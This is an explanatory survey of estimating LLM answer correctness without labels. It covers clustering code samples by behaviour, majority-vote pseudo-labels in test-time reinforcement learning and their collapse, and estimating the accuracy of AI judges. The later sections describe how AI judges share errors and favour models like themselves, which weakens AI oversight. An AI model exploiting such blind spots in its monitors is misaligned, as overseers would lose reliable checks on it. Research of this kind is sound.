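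Comparing the structure of the code helps because it ignores variable names and formatting, but it still separates different algorithms that do the same thing. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) compared grouping by structure with methods that run the code, using programs from three Gemini models. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests, grouping by structure selected a correct program 2 to 3 points less often than the best method that ran the code.

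Programs with equal outputs can still differ in speed, however. In the LiveCodeBench experiment, Ravuri and Amarasinghe put 52 tasks in a category for programs that took a valid approach but ran too slowly to pass.

Disagreement between programs is also informative if each input has only one right output, because at least one of two programs that differ must then be wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this into a bound. Let E be the probability that a sampled program gives the wrong output on a random input, and I the probability that two sampled programs give different outputs. They can differ only if at least one is wrong, so:

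I ≤ 2E

If pairs of programs disagree 30% of the time, the error rate must be at least 15%. Agreement doesn't set an upper limit on the error rate, since programs that all agree can all be wrong. In tests of 16 models on two sets of short Python tasks, disagreement revealed about two-thirds of the cases in which a model made errors. Ranking the models by how many tasks produced disagreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them with an answer key, with a correlation of at least 0.92. But a model that repeated its mistakes unusually often would rank too high.

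### Inputs that miss the difference

The argument for behavioural groups requires the programs in a group to agree on every valid input, but a computer can test only some of those inputs. If two programs differ on a share δ of inputs, the chance that none of m random inputs reveals the difference is (1 − δ)^m.

In the example, `>` and `>=` give different results only when the largest number occurs more than once. If each test list has five random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, about 0.25% of lists have such a tie, and there is a 95% chance that none of 20 lists does. With numbers from 1 to 10, about 23% of lists have one, and the chance that none of 20 does is 0.5%. Suppose 60 of 100 programs use `>` and 20 use `>=`. If no test list has a tie for largest, the method gives 80% confidence to a group in which a quarter of the programs are wrong. One list with a tie would split these 80 programs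 and leave the 60 correct ones as the largest group.

The choice of inputs also matters in practice. Jiang and colleagues kept the sampled programs fixed and changed only the inputs. With Gemini 3 Flash, one selection method was right on 97.9% of tasks when a model first listed kinds of input, such as an empty list or a list with duplicates, and then wrote examples of each. It was right on 89.4% with random inputs and 86.6% with only the examples in the task description. Switching between three ways of counting votes changed the result by at most 1.4 points.

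Generated inputs can also be invalid. An empty list has no largest number, so the function above returns 1, while another correct program may crash. When Jiang and colleagues discarded every program that failed on any generated input, accuracy on HumanEval+ was 44% to 77%. Methods that treated a crash as another output reached 92% to 99%. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), which applies behavioural clustering to problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, has a model write several input-checking programs and keeps an input only if at least 75% of them accept it.

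Good inputs cannot help much if the model rarely makes mistakes. On MBPP+, another set of short Python tasks, grouping programs by behaviour scored between 1.9 points lower and 0.6 points higher than taking the first program with valid syntax.

### Mistakes that many programs share

A large group can also be wrong because the programs share a misreading of the task. Suppose the task says to count list positions from 1, but 55 of the 100 programs count from 0, as Python does, and 35 are correct. The 55 wrong programs form the largest group. Better inputs would separate them from the correct programs but would not reduce their number.

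On HumanEval, four wrong answers from GPT-4o passed the threshold for a 2% error rate, and Ravuri and Amarasinghe traced all four to misunderstood prompts. One task was to sort whole numbers by the sum of their digits. The original wording left the treatment of minus signs unclear, so the error was partly due to the task itself. Ravuri added a sentence explaining that the first digit of a negative number counts as negative. After similar additions to the other three tasks, GPT-4o solved all four with high confidence.

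Wrong algorithms also caused some of the remaining confident errors, which the paper attributes entirely to misread prompts. On LiveCodeBench, the team found algorithms that, for example, took the best-looking option at each step when that didn't lead to the best overall result. The team had already removed tasks with misread prompts or several valid outputs. When it also removed the 17 tasks with wrong algorithms, the number of tasks it could solve without any errors rose from 54 to 78, so wrong algorithms must have been among the most confident errors.

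Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, found that the largest group was wrong in 52% of cases on harder contest problems, across three models. When at least one sampled program was correct, a wrong group outnumbered every correct one in only 12% of cases. Most of the failures were therefore on problems where the model never found a solution, and a selection method could do no better there than decline to answer.

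### Tasks with several right answers

Correct programs can also disagree with one another. Suppose the task no longer specifies which position to return when numbers tie. If 30 programs return the first position, 30 return the last, and 40 share the mistake of counting from 0, then 60% of the programs are correct but the largest group is wrong. Each group is still entirely correct or entirely incorrect, but the correct programs no longer form a single group. The bound I ≤ 2E also fails, because two correct programs can now differ. Dai and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30% of contest problems have more than one right output.

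Semantic triangulation tries to handle both shared mistakes and multiple right answers. It has the model solve a related problem that needs a different algorithm, then checks whether the two solutions are consistent with each other. In one example, a program receives a pattern such as "a?a" and a target such as "ab". It must replace each question mark with a letter so that the target's letters appear in order, which here gives "aba". Some patterns have several valid answers. GPT-4o solved this problem in 7% of samples, while its most common wrong behaviour appeared in 23%.

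The method prompts the model for two more kinds of program. One lists every valid answer for a given pattern and target, and the other lists every target that could have led to a given answer. If a program of each kind gives consistent results, the method treats the list of valid answers as correct and keeps an original program only if its outputs are on that list. In this example, the method picked the correct program.

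This can beat voting because common mistakes are less likely to match. Two samples for the original problem are both correct with probability 0.07² = 0.0049, but share the most common mistake with probability 0.23² = 0.0529, about eleven times as often. Suppose the model also solves the related problem 7% of the time, but makes the matching mistake there only 1% of the time. Correct solutions still match with probability 0.0049, but the mistakes match with probability 0.23 × 0.01 = 0.0023, less than half as often.

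Dai and colleagues compared triangulation with a rule that answers only when at least half of 30 programs agree. Averaged over three models on 175 LiveCodeBench problems, triangulation was right about 7 percentage points more often when it gave an answer. With GPT-4o, it solved five problems on which the majority rule declined to answer. On 31 problems that each had several correct outputs, its lead was 10 points, but this was not statistically significant with so few problems.

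These are modest gains for a method that uses about five times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as picking the largest group. Shared mistakes still caused 17% of its failures, often because the model solved the backwards problem by reusing its solution to the original one and so repeated the mistake.

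## The most common answer used as a training label

Developers can use the largest group of answers to train a model as well as to select an answer. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a model on questions that have no answer key by treating the model's most common answer to each question as correct.

### From voting to training

TTRL builds on self-consistency voting, a method from 2022 in which a model solves the same problem many times and returns the final answer it reaches most often. Only final answers count, so two different solutions that both reach the answer 42 are grouped together. The method suits mathematics, where a program can usually check whether two answers are equal.

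Voting leaves the model unchanged. TTRL adds a training loop:

1. Sample many responses to each question and extract their final answers.
2. Take the most frequent answer as a pseudo-label, meaning a label that an algorithm generates and then treats as true.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every response with that answer and 0 to the rest.
4. Update the model to make the rewarded responses more likely, then return to step 1 with the updated model.

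Researchers call the most frequent answer the majority even if it has fewer than half of the votes. In the set-up that Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, describe, the model writes 64 responses to each question for the vote and trains on 32 of them. An algorithm called GRPO turns the rewards into updates by comparing each response with the others in its group:

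A = (r − r̄) / s

Here r is the response's reward, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes a response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If all the responses agree, every A is 0 and the question has no direct effect on the model.

The reported gains are large. The table gives Liao and colleagues' figures for the share of single responses that were correct before and after TTRL. AIME and AMC are competitions for school students, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems. TTRL trains each model on the same questions later used to test it, but without the correct answers.

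| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% → 36.4% | 12.5% → 71.7% | 50.4% → 88.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.0% → 13.3% | 19.4% → 31.3% | 43.9% → 61.6% |

Some of this improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is a base model, not yet trained to follow instructions. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026), TTRL raised the instruction-tuned version's MATH-500 score only from 73.2% to 77.9%. The base model's 40-point gain may therefore come largely from learning to present answers it could already find.

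Wang and colleagues ran TTRL on 30 combinations of five models and six test sets, and scored each model at the end of training rather than at its peak. Accuracy rose in 23 combinations and fell in four, and training collapsed in the other three. The largest of the four falls was from 39.5% to 10.9%, for a small Qwen model on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test.

### Right rewards from a wrong label

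*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the loop can go wrong. Out of 32 responses, 18 share one wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 give other wrong answers. TTRL rewards the 18, so A is about 0.88 for them and −1.13 for all the others. The update therefore makes the correct answer less likely and the common mistake more likely.

A wrong pseudo-label makes fewer rewards wrong when the model's answers are scattered. Suppose that 6 of the 32 responses share the same wrong answer, making it the label, while 2 are correct and the other 24 give various other wrong answers. Those 24 receive a reward of 0, as they would with a correct label, so 75% of the rewards are right. Zuo and colleagues called this the "lucky hit" effect and used it to explain why TTRL can work on questions that the model mostly gets wrong.

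Lucky hits make the rewards look accurate even when training on them reinforces a wrong answer. All six positive rewards in this example go to wrong responses. GRPO gives each of those responses an advantage (A) of 2.08 and every other response −0.48, so training discourages the two correct responses along with the other 24 wrong ones. Lucky hits also depend on the responses giving many different answers, and training reduces that variety. Once 30 of the 32 responses give the same wrong answer, at most two rewards can be right.

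Shen and colleagues checked the rewards during a TTRL run on MATH-500. About 94.7% were right in the first 15 updates and 94.2% in the last 15, so the labels did not improve as the model trained. In the last 15 updates, 82% of the errors were rewards for wrong responses. These errors matter most for training, but an overall accuracy of 94% can hide them.

### Two ways for a majority to be wrong

Taking more samples fixes some wrong majorities but not others. Wang and colleagues separate the two by comparing the vote with the population mode, the answer that the model would give most often if it were possible to sample without limit. For one question with two possible answers, let:

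- B be 1 if the population mode is wrong and 0 if it is right
- V be the probability that the vote differs from the population mode
- U be the probability that the vote is wrong

If the mode is right, the vote is wrong only when it differs from the mode, so U = V. If the mode is wrong, the vote is wrong unless it differs from the mode, so U = 1 − V. Both cases fit one formula:

U = B + (1 − 2B)V

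V is sampling noise, and it shrinks quickly. If each sample is right with probability ρ and there are m samples, then:

V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

This is an upper limit, and the exact values are lower. The table gives the exact probability that the majority is wrong.

| Chance that one sample is right | 1 sample | 33 samples | 65 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 12% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 88% | 95% |

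Taking more samples makes the most common answer more likely to be right on the first kind of question and more likely to be wrong on the second. The votes alone don't show which kind a question is, because about 60% of the samples share the leading answer in both cases.

Suppose 70% of the questions in a set are of the first kind and 30% are of the second. The share of wrong pseudo-labels is 46% with one sample per question, 35% with 33 samples and 32% with 65. It never falls below 30%, the share of questions on which the model is more likely to give the wrong answer.

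When a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one can get the most votes with less than half the total, for instance with 40% if no wrong answer has more than 30%. But if the most likely answer is wrong, noise is less likely to put the correct answer ahead than it would be with only two possible answers, because votes for other answers may go to another wrong one.

Wang and colleagues compared votes of 16, 32 and 64 samples on AMC problems and found that labels and training were steadier with more samples, as the formula predicts. They also designed a training method that makes more cautious updates when a vote is close. It matched or beat the best of three other label-free methods in 24 of the 30 combinations, including two in which every method collapsed. The new method is meant to address sampling noise, not to correct a wrong population mode.

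### What repeated training does to one question

The decomposition describes a single vote, but TTRL votes again after each update. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and let β set how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. If an update ran to its optimum, the new probability would be:

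p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not the answer is correct. With β = 1, a majority answer with a probability of 40% would rise to 64% after one update, 83% after two and 93% after three. Real updates go only part of the way, but as long as the same answer remains the most common, its probability approaches 1. He and colleagues call this sharpening, because it raises the probability of the answer the model already gave most often.

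Sharpening explains how accuracy can rise when many labels are wrong. In the example, the model starts with a 0.6 chance of answering correctly on 70% of the questions and a 0.4 chance on the other 30%, so its average accuracy is 54%. Complete sharpening raises this by 16 points to 70%, because the model now always answers the first group correctly, though it loses every correct answer it used to give on the second.

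*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) looked for such losses by following individual problems through training. Across three models and two test sets, the models solved 44.5% of the problems both at the start and at the end of training. Accuracy fell on 21.6% of the problems, and the models learned to solve only 0.7%.

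These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall scores. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the paper reports that accuracy fell on 53.8% of the problems in one place and on more than 60% in another, with an average loss of 63 points per problem. Yet the model's overall accuracy on the same test rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Even at 53.8%, the remaining problems would have had to gain about 91 points on average, which is impossible if the model could already solve many of them. The per-problem figures come from training samples and the overall scores from a separate evaluation, so the two may not measure the same thing. Sharpening can be expected to cause losses of this kind, but the ratio of 31 damaged problems to every one learned is not reliable.

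Lin and colleagues found that, on problems the model ended up getting wrong, the correct answer was often the most common one early in training and then almost disappeared. They call this early period the extinction window and identify it by a high flip rate, which is the share of problems whose most common answer changes from one step to the next. On MATH-500, the correct answer made up 41.1% of Llama's samples while the flip rate was high but only 3.3% after it had fallen.

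The flip rate can be measured without labels, but it also falls when a model settles on the right answer, so it shows when the labels are becoming fixed, not whether they are correct. Lin and colleagues used the flip rate to weaken or skip some updates and to give a small reward to common minority answers. Average accuracy on four tests rose from 42.3% with plain TTRL to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B.

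When a model's most likely answers are mostly wrong from the start, sharpening has few correct answers to preserve. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, starting from an accuracy of 0.8%. Almost all of its pseudo-labels were wrong throughout training. The average share of responses that agreed with the majority still climbed towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. Accuracy had little room to fall, but the run shows that agreement can become nearly perfect without any improvement in the answers.

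### Why large training sets collapse

On large training sets, models trained on majority votes end up much less accurate than the original votes. Sharpening each question towards its initial majority can't explain this, because it would only bring the model to the accuracy of those votes. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with majority-vote rewards. At first it matched or beat a copy trained with the true answers. Then its accuracy fell while agreement among its answers kept rising. The team varied four training settings and tried five label-free rewards, and nearly every run eventually got worse. With the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

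Over 600 steps, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that a model can fit a few problems with small local changes, but fitting many requires changes that affect all its answers. They found that the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, gives a mathematical account of why more problems could be worse. In his simplest model, each of N problems has two possible answers, "+" and "−". The model's preference on problem i is a number zᵢ, which is positive if it leans towards "+" and negative if it leans towards "−". The probability of "+" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−zᵢ)). With three samples per vote, the average push from training on one problem is:

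F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The push always favours the answer that is already ahead. But problems in a neural network share parameters, so training on one also moves the others:

dzᵢ/dt = (η/N) F(zᵢ) + ηλ²⟨F⟩

η is the step size, λ is the strength of the shared influence, and ⟨F⟩ is the average push over all problems. The first term sharpens each problem separately and slows as N grows, because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second term pushes every problem towards the same answer at a speed that does not depend on N.

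If half the problems lean each way, the pushes cancel and ⟨F⟩ is 0. Random sampling creates a slight imbalance, however, and the imbalance grows while the problems are undecided, with p between about 0.21 and 0.79. Extra problems keep the model undecided for longer, which gives the imbalance more time to grow. Above a critical number of problems, it overwhelms their separate preferences:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)])

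In this formula, δ is the initial imbalance, a is how far each problem leans at the start, and F* is the largest value of F, about 0.096. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and a starting preference of about 62% for the leading answer, the critical number was 536. Accuracy stayed near the original majority answers' 80% below that number but fell to 50% above it, because the model gave the same answer to every problem, which also made agreement almost perfect. Doubling λ reduced the critical number to just over a fifth of its original value.

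Ding also trained a small neural network to say which of two groups of three digits has the larger sum. A version built so that no shared influence could push all answers the same way never collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared influence back, virtually every run did, which is good evidence for the mechanism in that network. His predictions of collapse from measurements of the untrained network were right in 71% of cases, no better than predicting collapse every time. He did not test a pretrained language model.

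One safeguard is to reward the network for keeping its answers balanced overall. When Ding tried this, the network stopped giving the same answer to everything, but it settled on another pattern unrelated to the sums, and accuracy still fell to chance. Checking only for identical answers would have missed this failure.

He and colleagues used collapse to choose models for ordinary training with true answers. Their Model Collapse Step is the point at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards are right. Seven models reached it after 14 to 195 steps, and those that took longer to reach it gained more from training with true answers. The test needed 5.6 times fewer tokens than fully training every model. Finding the step requires an answer key, because its definition compares each reward with the true one, although He and colleagues say the test requires no true answers.

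### Gains from rewards that carry no information

A model can improve under TTRL even when its pseudo-labels are wrong. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which a clear majority of Qwen3-1.7B-Base's responses gave the same wrong answer. After 100 training steps, none of the pseudo-labels matched the true answers, yet accuracy rose on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which the model had not trained on. The team attributes this to sharpening that carries over to other questions, where the model's preferred answer may be right. Learning a better answer format could also contribute.

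*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reports a more extreme case, in which some base models improved even when the rewards were random or otherwise unrelated to correctness. The effect depends on the model. He and colleagues also found that Qwen models were more stable under majority-vote training than Llama models.

A rise in test scores does not show that the largest clusters contained the right answers. A fairer test is to train a second copy of the model in the same way but with random rewards. If voting raises accuracy from 40% to 60% and random rewards raise it to 55%, only about 5 of the 20 points can be attributed to the votes. The comparison should include more than one family of models, and the accuracy of the pseudo-labels should be checked separately against known answers.

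### Checking answers with tools

Liao and colleagues try to correct wrong majorities by checking the responses with code. A second language model turns the calculations in each response into a short Python program, and the response passes if the program's result matches the response's final answer. Each response that passes counts as ω votes instead of one. Training then continues as in TTRL.

In the earlier example with 18 matching wrong responses and 10 correct ones, suppose that ω is 5 and that 8 of the correct responses pass the check. The correct answer then has 2 + 8 × 5 = 42 votes. If 2 of the 18 wrong responses also pass, the wrong answer has 16 + 2 × 5 = 26 votes and loses. If 6 of them pass, it has 12 + 6 × 5 = 42 votes and ties, so the method can overturn a wrong majority only if the check rejects enough of the wrong responses.

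Tool checking raised average accuracy across the three tests by 1.5 to 2.9 points over TTRL for each of five models. The largest relative gain was 31.6%, for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8%, or about one and a half more correct answers out of 30. On MATH-500, the gains were 1.1 to 2.2 points, but repeated evaluations of the same method often varied by more than that. Gains were larger on harder problems, which is expected if wrong majorities are more common there.

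The tool is reliable at arithmetic, but it runs a program that a language model derived from the response. If the response misreads the problem, the program may repeat the misreading and confirm the wrong answer. Checking the final result against the original problem is more reliable, where that is possible. In the number game Countdown, for example, a player must combine given numbers to reach a target, and anyone can check whether a proposed expression does so. He et al. found that Qwen models trained on their own judgements of Countdown solutions did much better than models trained on confidence alone. The task made those judgements easier to get right.

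### A corrector trained on labels

TRUER, the method from Shen and colleagues, uses outside evidence from other problems with known answers. The team trained a language model on them to judge whether a proposed solution is correct. They gave extra weight to wrong majority answers and correct minority answers, because voting misleads in those cases. For the MATH-500 tests, the team set aside 130 problems to train this judge and used the other 370 for label-free training.

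During label-free training, the corrector stays fixed and gives a solution with the most common answer a score from 0 to 9. If the score is 5 or more, that answer becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise, the corrector scores the second most common answer. If neither passes, all rewards are 0 and the model does not learn directly from that question.

TRUER had higher accuracy than TTRL in all nine configurations that Shen and colleagues tested. The table shows four of them, all of which trained Qwen3-1.7B.

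| Test | Size of corrector | Model accuracy, TTRL → TRUER | Rewards that were right, TTRL → TRUER |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 1.7 billion parameters | 56.1% → 57.1% | 74.8% → 86.1% |
| AMC 2023 | 4 billion parameters | 56.1% → 59.4% | 74.8% → 89.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 1.7 billion parameters | 20.2% → 21.5% | 61.4% → 86.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 4 billion parameters | 20.2% → 24.8% | 61.4% → 88.3% |

The rewards improved far more than the model's accuracy did. A corrector of the same size as the model raised accuracy by only about 1 point. The larger corrector raised it by 3 to 5 points, so part of the benefit probably comes from using a stronger model as the judge. On AIME 2024, the model trained with the larger corrector scored 24.7%, the same as when it trained with the true answers, but the two tests have only 40 and 30 questions.

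Two other comparisons isolate the corrector's effect better. On the same 92,160 responses from a MATH-500 run, TRUER made 3,365 reward errors and majority voting made 5,100. TRUER rewarded 73% fewer wrong responses, although it withheld rewards from more correct ones. Shen and colleagues also compared the corrector with the same model before its training on labels. On responses from a TTRL run, the untrained version accepted 52% of wrong answers and the trained version accepted 18%. Asking a model to check the vote is therefore not enough, and much of the corrector's ability to reject wrong answers comes from training on labels.

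The corrector can also help on problems other than those its labels came from. Shen and colleagues trained a corrector only on MATH problems and used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AMC 2023. The share of correct rewards rose from 61.5% to 89.5%. But both sets are competition mathematics with short answers, so this is little evidence about whether the corrector would work on medical or legal questions.

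## Agreement among several models or judges

Shen and colleagues needed labels to find out how often their corrector was wrong. With several judges, it is sometimes possible to estimate how often each one is wrong from their verdicts alone. If the judges' mistakes are unrelated, accurate judges will agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do, so the pattern of agreement is evidence of each judge's accuracy. Using different models as judges might avoid the shared misconceptions found in repeated samples from one model.

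### Clustering items by their verdicts

Suppose three AI judges each mark 1,000 answers as correct or incorrect. Each answer has one of eight patterns of verdicts, such as "correct, correct, incorrect". A latent-class model assumes that each answer belongs to one of two hidden classes and that the class determines how likely each verdict is. Fitting the latent-class model clusters the answers by their verdicts, without using the answers' wording or embeddings.

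Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed such a model for patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true entry may be unknown. Let eⱼ(k, c) be the probability that judge j gives verdict k when the true class is c, and let π(c) be the share of items in class c. The probability that an item with verdicts k₁, k₂ and k₃ belongs to class c is then:

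P(c | k₁, k₂, k₃) ∝ π(c) × e₁(k₁, c) × e₂(k₂, c) × e₃(k₃, c)

Neither the classes nor the error rates are known at the start, so the EM (expectation-maximization) algorithm estimates them in turn:

1. Guess the class of each item, for instance from the majority verdict.
2. Calculate each judge's error rates as if those classes were true.
3. Use the error rates to update the class probabilities, then return to step 2 until the numbers stop changing.

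The algorithm, which Dawid and Skene describe as "slow but sure", is sure only to find error rates that fit the verdicts well. Treating these as the judges' real error rates takes two assumptions. The first is that the judges err independently once the true class is fixed, which justifies multiplying the probabilities. The second is needed to name the clusters, because swapping the two classes, along with all the error rates, fits the verdicts equally well. The usual assumption is that most judges do better than chance.

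Language models sometimes judge answers only slightly better than chance. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested two open models as judges of calculations about solar cells. Without a reference answer, Qwen3-14B accepted 45.7% of the wrong answers and Qwen3-8B accepted 58.0%. Their agreement with the answer key was 0.087 and 0.112 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

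### Three judges without an answer key

The simplest case has equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, and judges who are equally accurate on both. Let the truth y be +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, and write each verdict v in the same way. The product vy is +1 when a judge is right and −1 when the judge is wrong. For a judge with accuracy p, its average is:

b = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

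So b is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. Since y² = 1, the product of two verdicts v₁v₂ equals (v₁y)(v₂y). If the judges err independently, the average of this product is the product of the two averages:

q₁₂ = b₁b₂

Measuring q₁₂ takes no labels, because it is the share of answers on which the two judges agree minus the share on which they disagree. A third judge adds q₁₃ = b₁b₃ and q₂₃ = b₂b₃. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves only judge 1:

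b₁² = q₁₂ × q₁₃ / q₂₃

If the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the b values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. From the products, b₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so b₁ is 0.8 and judge 1's accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation recovers the other two judges' accuracies.

The square root could also be −0.8. Three judges with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would agree just as often, and the method rules them out only by assuming that most judges beat chance. It also needs judges who beat chance by a clear margin. For two judges who each have an accuracy of 0.55, the expected product is 0.01, but with 1,000 answers the measured value typically varies by about 0.03, so even its sign is unreliable.

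*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) uses all the pairs at once when there are more than three judges. Its spectral method arranges the pairwise statistics in a table. In the simple case above, every entry off the diagonal is bᵢbⱼ. Replacing each diagonal entry with bᵢ² makes the table's leading eigenvector proportional to the list of b values. The eigenvector's entries rank the judges and serve as their weights in a vote. This vote was typically more accurate than most of the individual judges, but not necessarily more accurate than the best one.

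### When two judges share mistakes

Now suppose that judges 2 and 3 make some of the same mistakes. Their accuracies are still 0.8 and 0.7, but they are both wrong on 11% of the answers instead of the 6% expected if their errors were independent. This raises q₂₃ from 0.24 to 0.44 and leaves the other two products unchanged.

| Judge | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if judges 2 and 3 share errors |
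|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The method treats the extra agreement as evidence of accuracy, so it raises its accuracy estimates for the two judges who share mistakes and lowers its estimate for the best judge, who disagrees with them. These estimates also make the individual verdicts less reliable. Judge 1 disagrees with both other judges on 16% of the answers and is right on 62% of those, but the estimated accuracies imply that judge 1 is right on only 11%.

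Collecting more verdicts would not expose the mistake, because three independent judges with accuracies of 0.80, 0.91 and 0.77 would produce the same eight patterns in the same proportions. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks for AI agents, has a similar problem with three real judges. GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average score of 5.37, while Grok 4.5 gave 6.24 and Qwen3.8-Max gave 6.38. *K-Bench* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol clearly differs from the other two, but that this doesn't make them right.

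With a fourth judge, we can test whether the judges err independently, but we can't always correct the estimates if they don't. If all four err independently, q₁₂q₃₄, q₁₃q₂₄ and q₁₄q₂₃ must be equal, because each is the product of all four b values. Suppose judge 4 errs independently of the others and has an accuracy of 0.85. The three products are then 0.134, 0.134 and 0.246, so some judges must share errors. But the pair that shares errors could be judges 2 and 3 or judges 1 and 4. The verdict patterns would be exactly the same if it were judges 1 and 4 and the four accuracies were 0.80, 0.91, 0.77 and 0.76.

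Real judges can also split into groups. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), language models tried to find the step at which an AI agent's work went wrong. One group tended to pick early steps, while the other picked later ones and more often found no mistake. An answer key built from their combined verdicts would depend on how many judges came from each group.

### How often models share mistakes

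In the three-judge example, the correlation between the errors of judges 2 and 3 is only 0.27. Language models often share more than that.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They used existing results from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong choices |
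|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for these similarities. One model from Google and another from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Picking judges from different companies is therefore a weak safeguard against shared errors.

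The random baseline probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and even unrelated models might choose the same one. But the Dawid–Skene model requires the models' answers to be independent given the true answer, and a tempting wrong option violates this whether or not the models are related.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for accuracy with a measure called CAPA:

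κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that two models choose the same option, and c_exp is what that probability would be if they were independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For example, two models that are each right on 70% of four-option questions would then agree on 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 52% of them. If they actually agree on 76%, κ is (0.76 − 0.52)/0.48 = 0.5. Among 130 open models, κ was higher for more capable models, even when the models compared came from different developers.

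The team also had nine models judge, without a reference answer, free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions. Judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. This is partly because better models tend to be more similar to the judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the team controlled for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

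Such a judge will rank models higher if they make the same mistakes it does. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. The judges graded each answer by comparing it with their own, so they marked shared mistakes as correct and marked correct answers as wrong when their own were mistaken.

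### What a panel of judges adds

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. On three of the four datasets, the models judged how short texts relate, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and the label was the majority view of 100 people. The fourth dataset, RewardBench, contains pairs of responses in which one is known to be better.

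| Dataset | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Dawid–Skene | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 70.7% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 77.6% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 89.5% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

Dawid–Skene beat a simple majority only on AlphaNLI, and the best single judge beat both on three of the four datasets. However, finding the best judge requires labels, so the table doesn't show that a user without labels should rely on one judge. Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it would have been if the judges were independent. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence.

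Kohli summarizes the overlap as an effective number of judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On MNLI ρ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. People often disagree about these items, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the effective number was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

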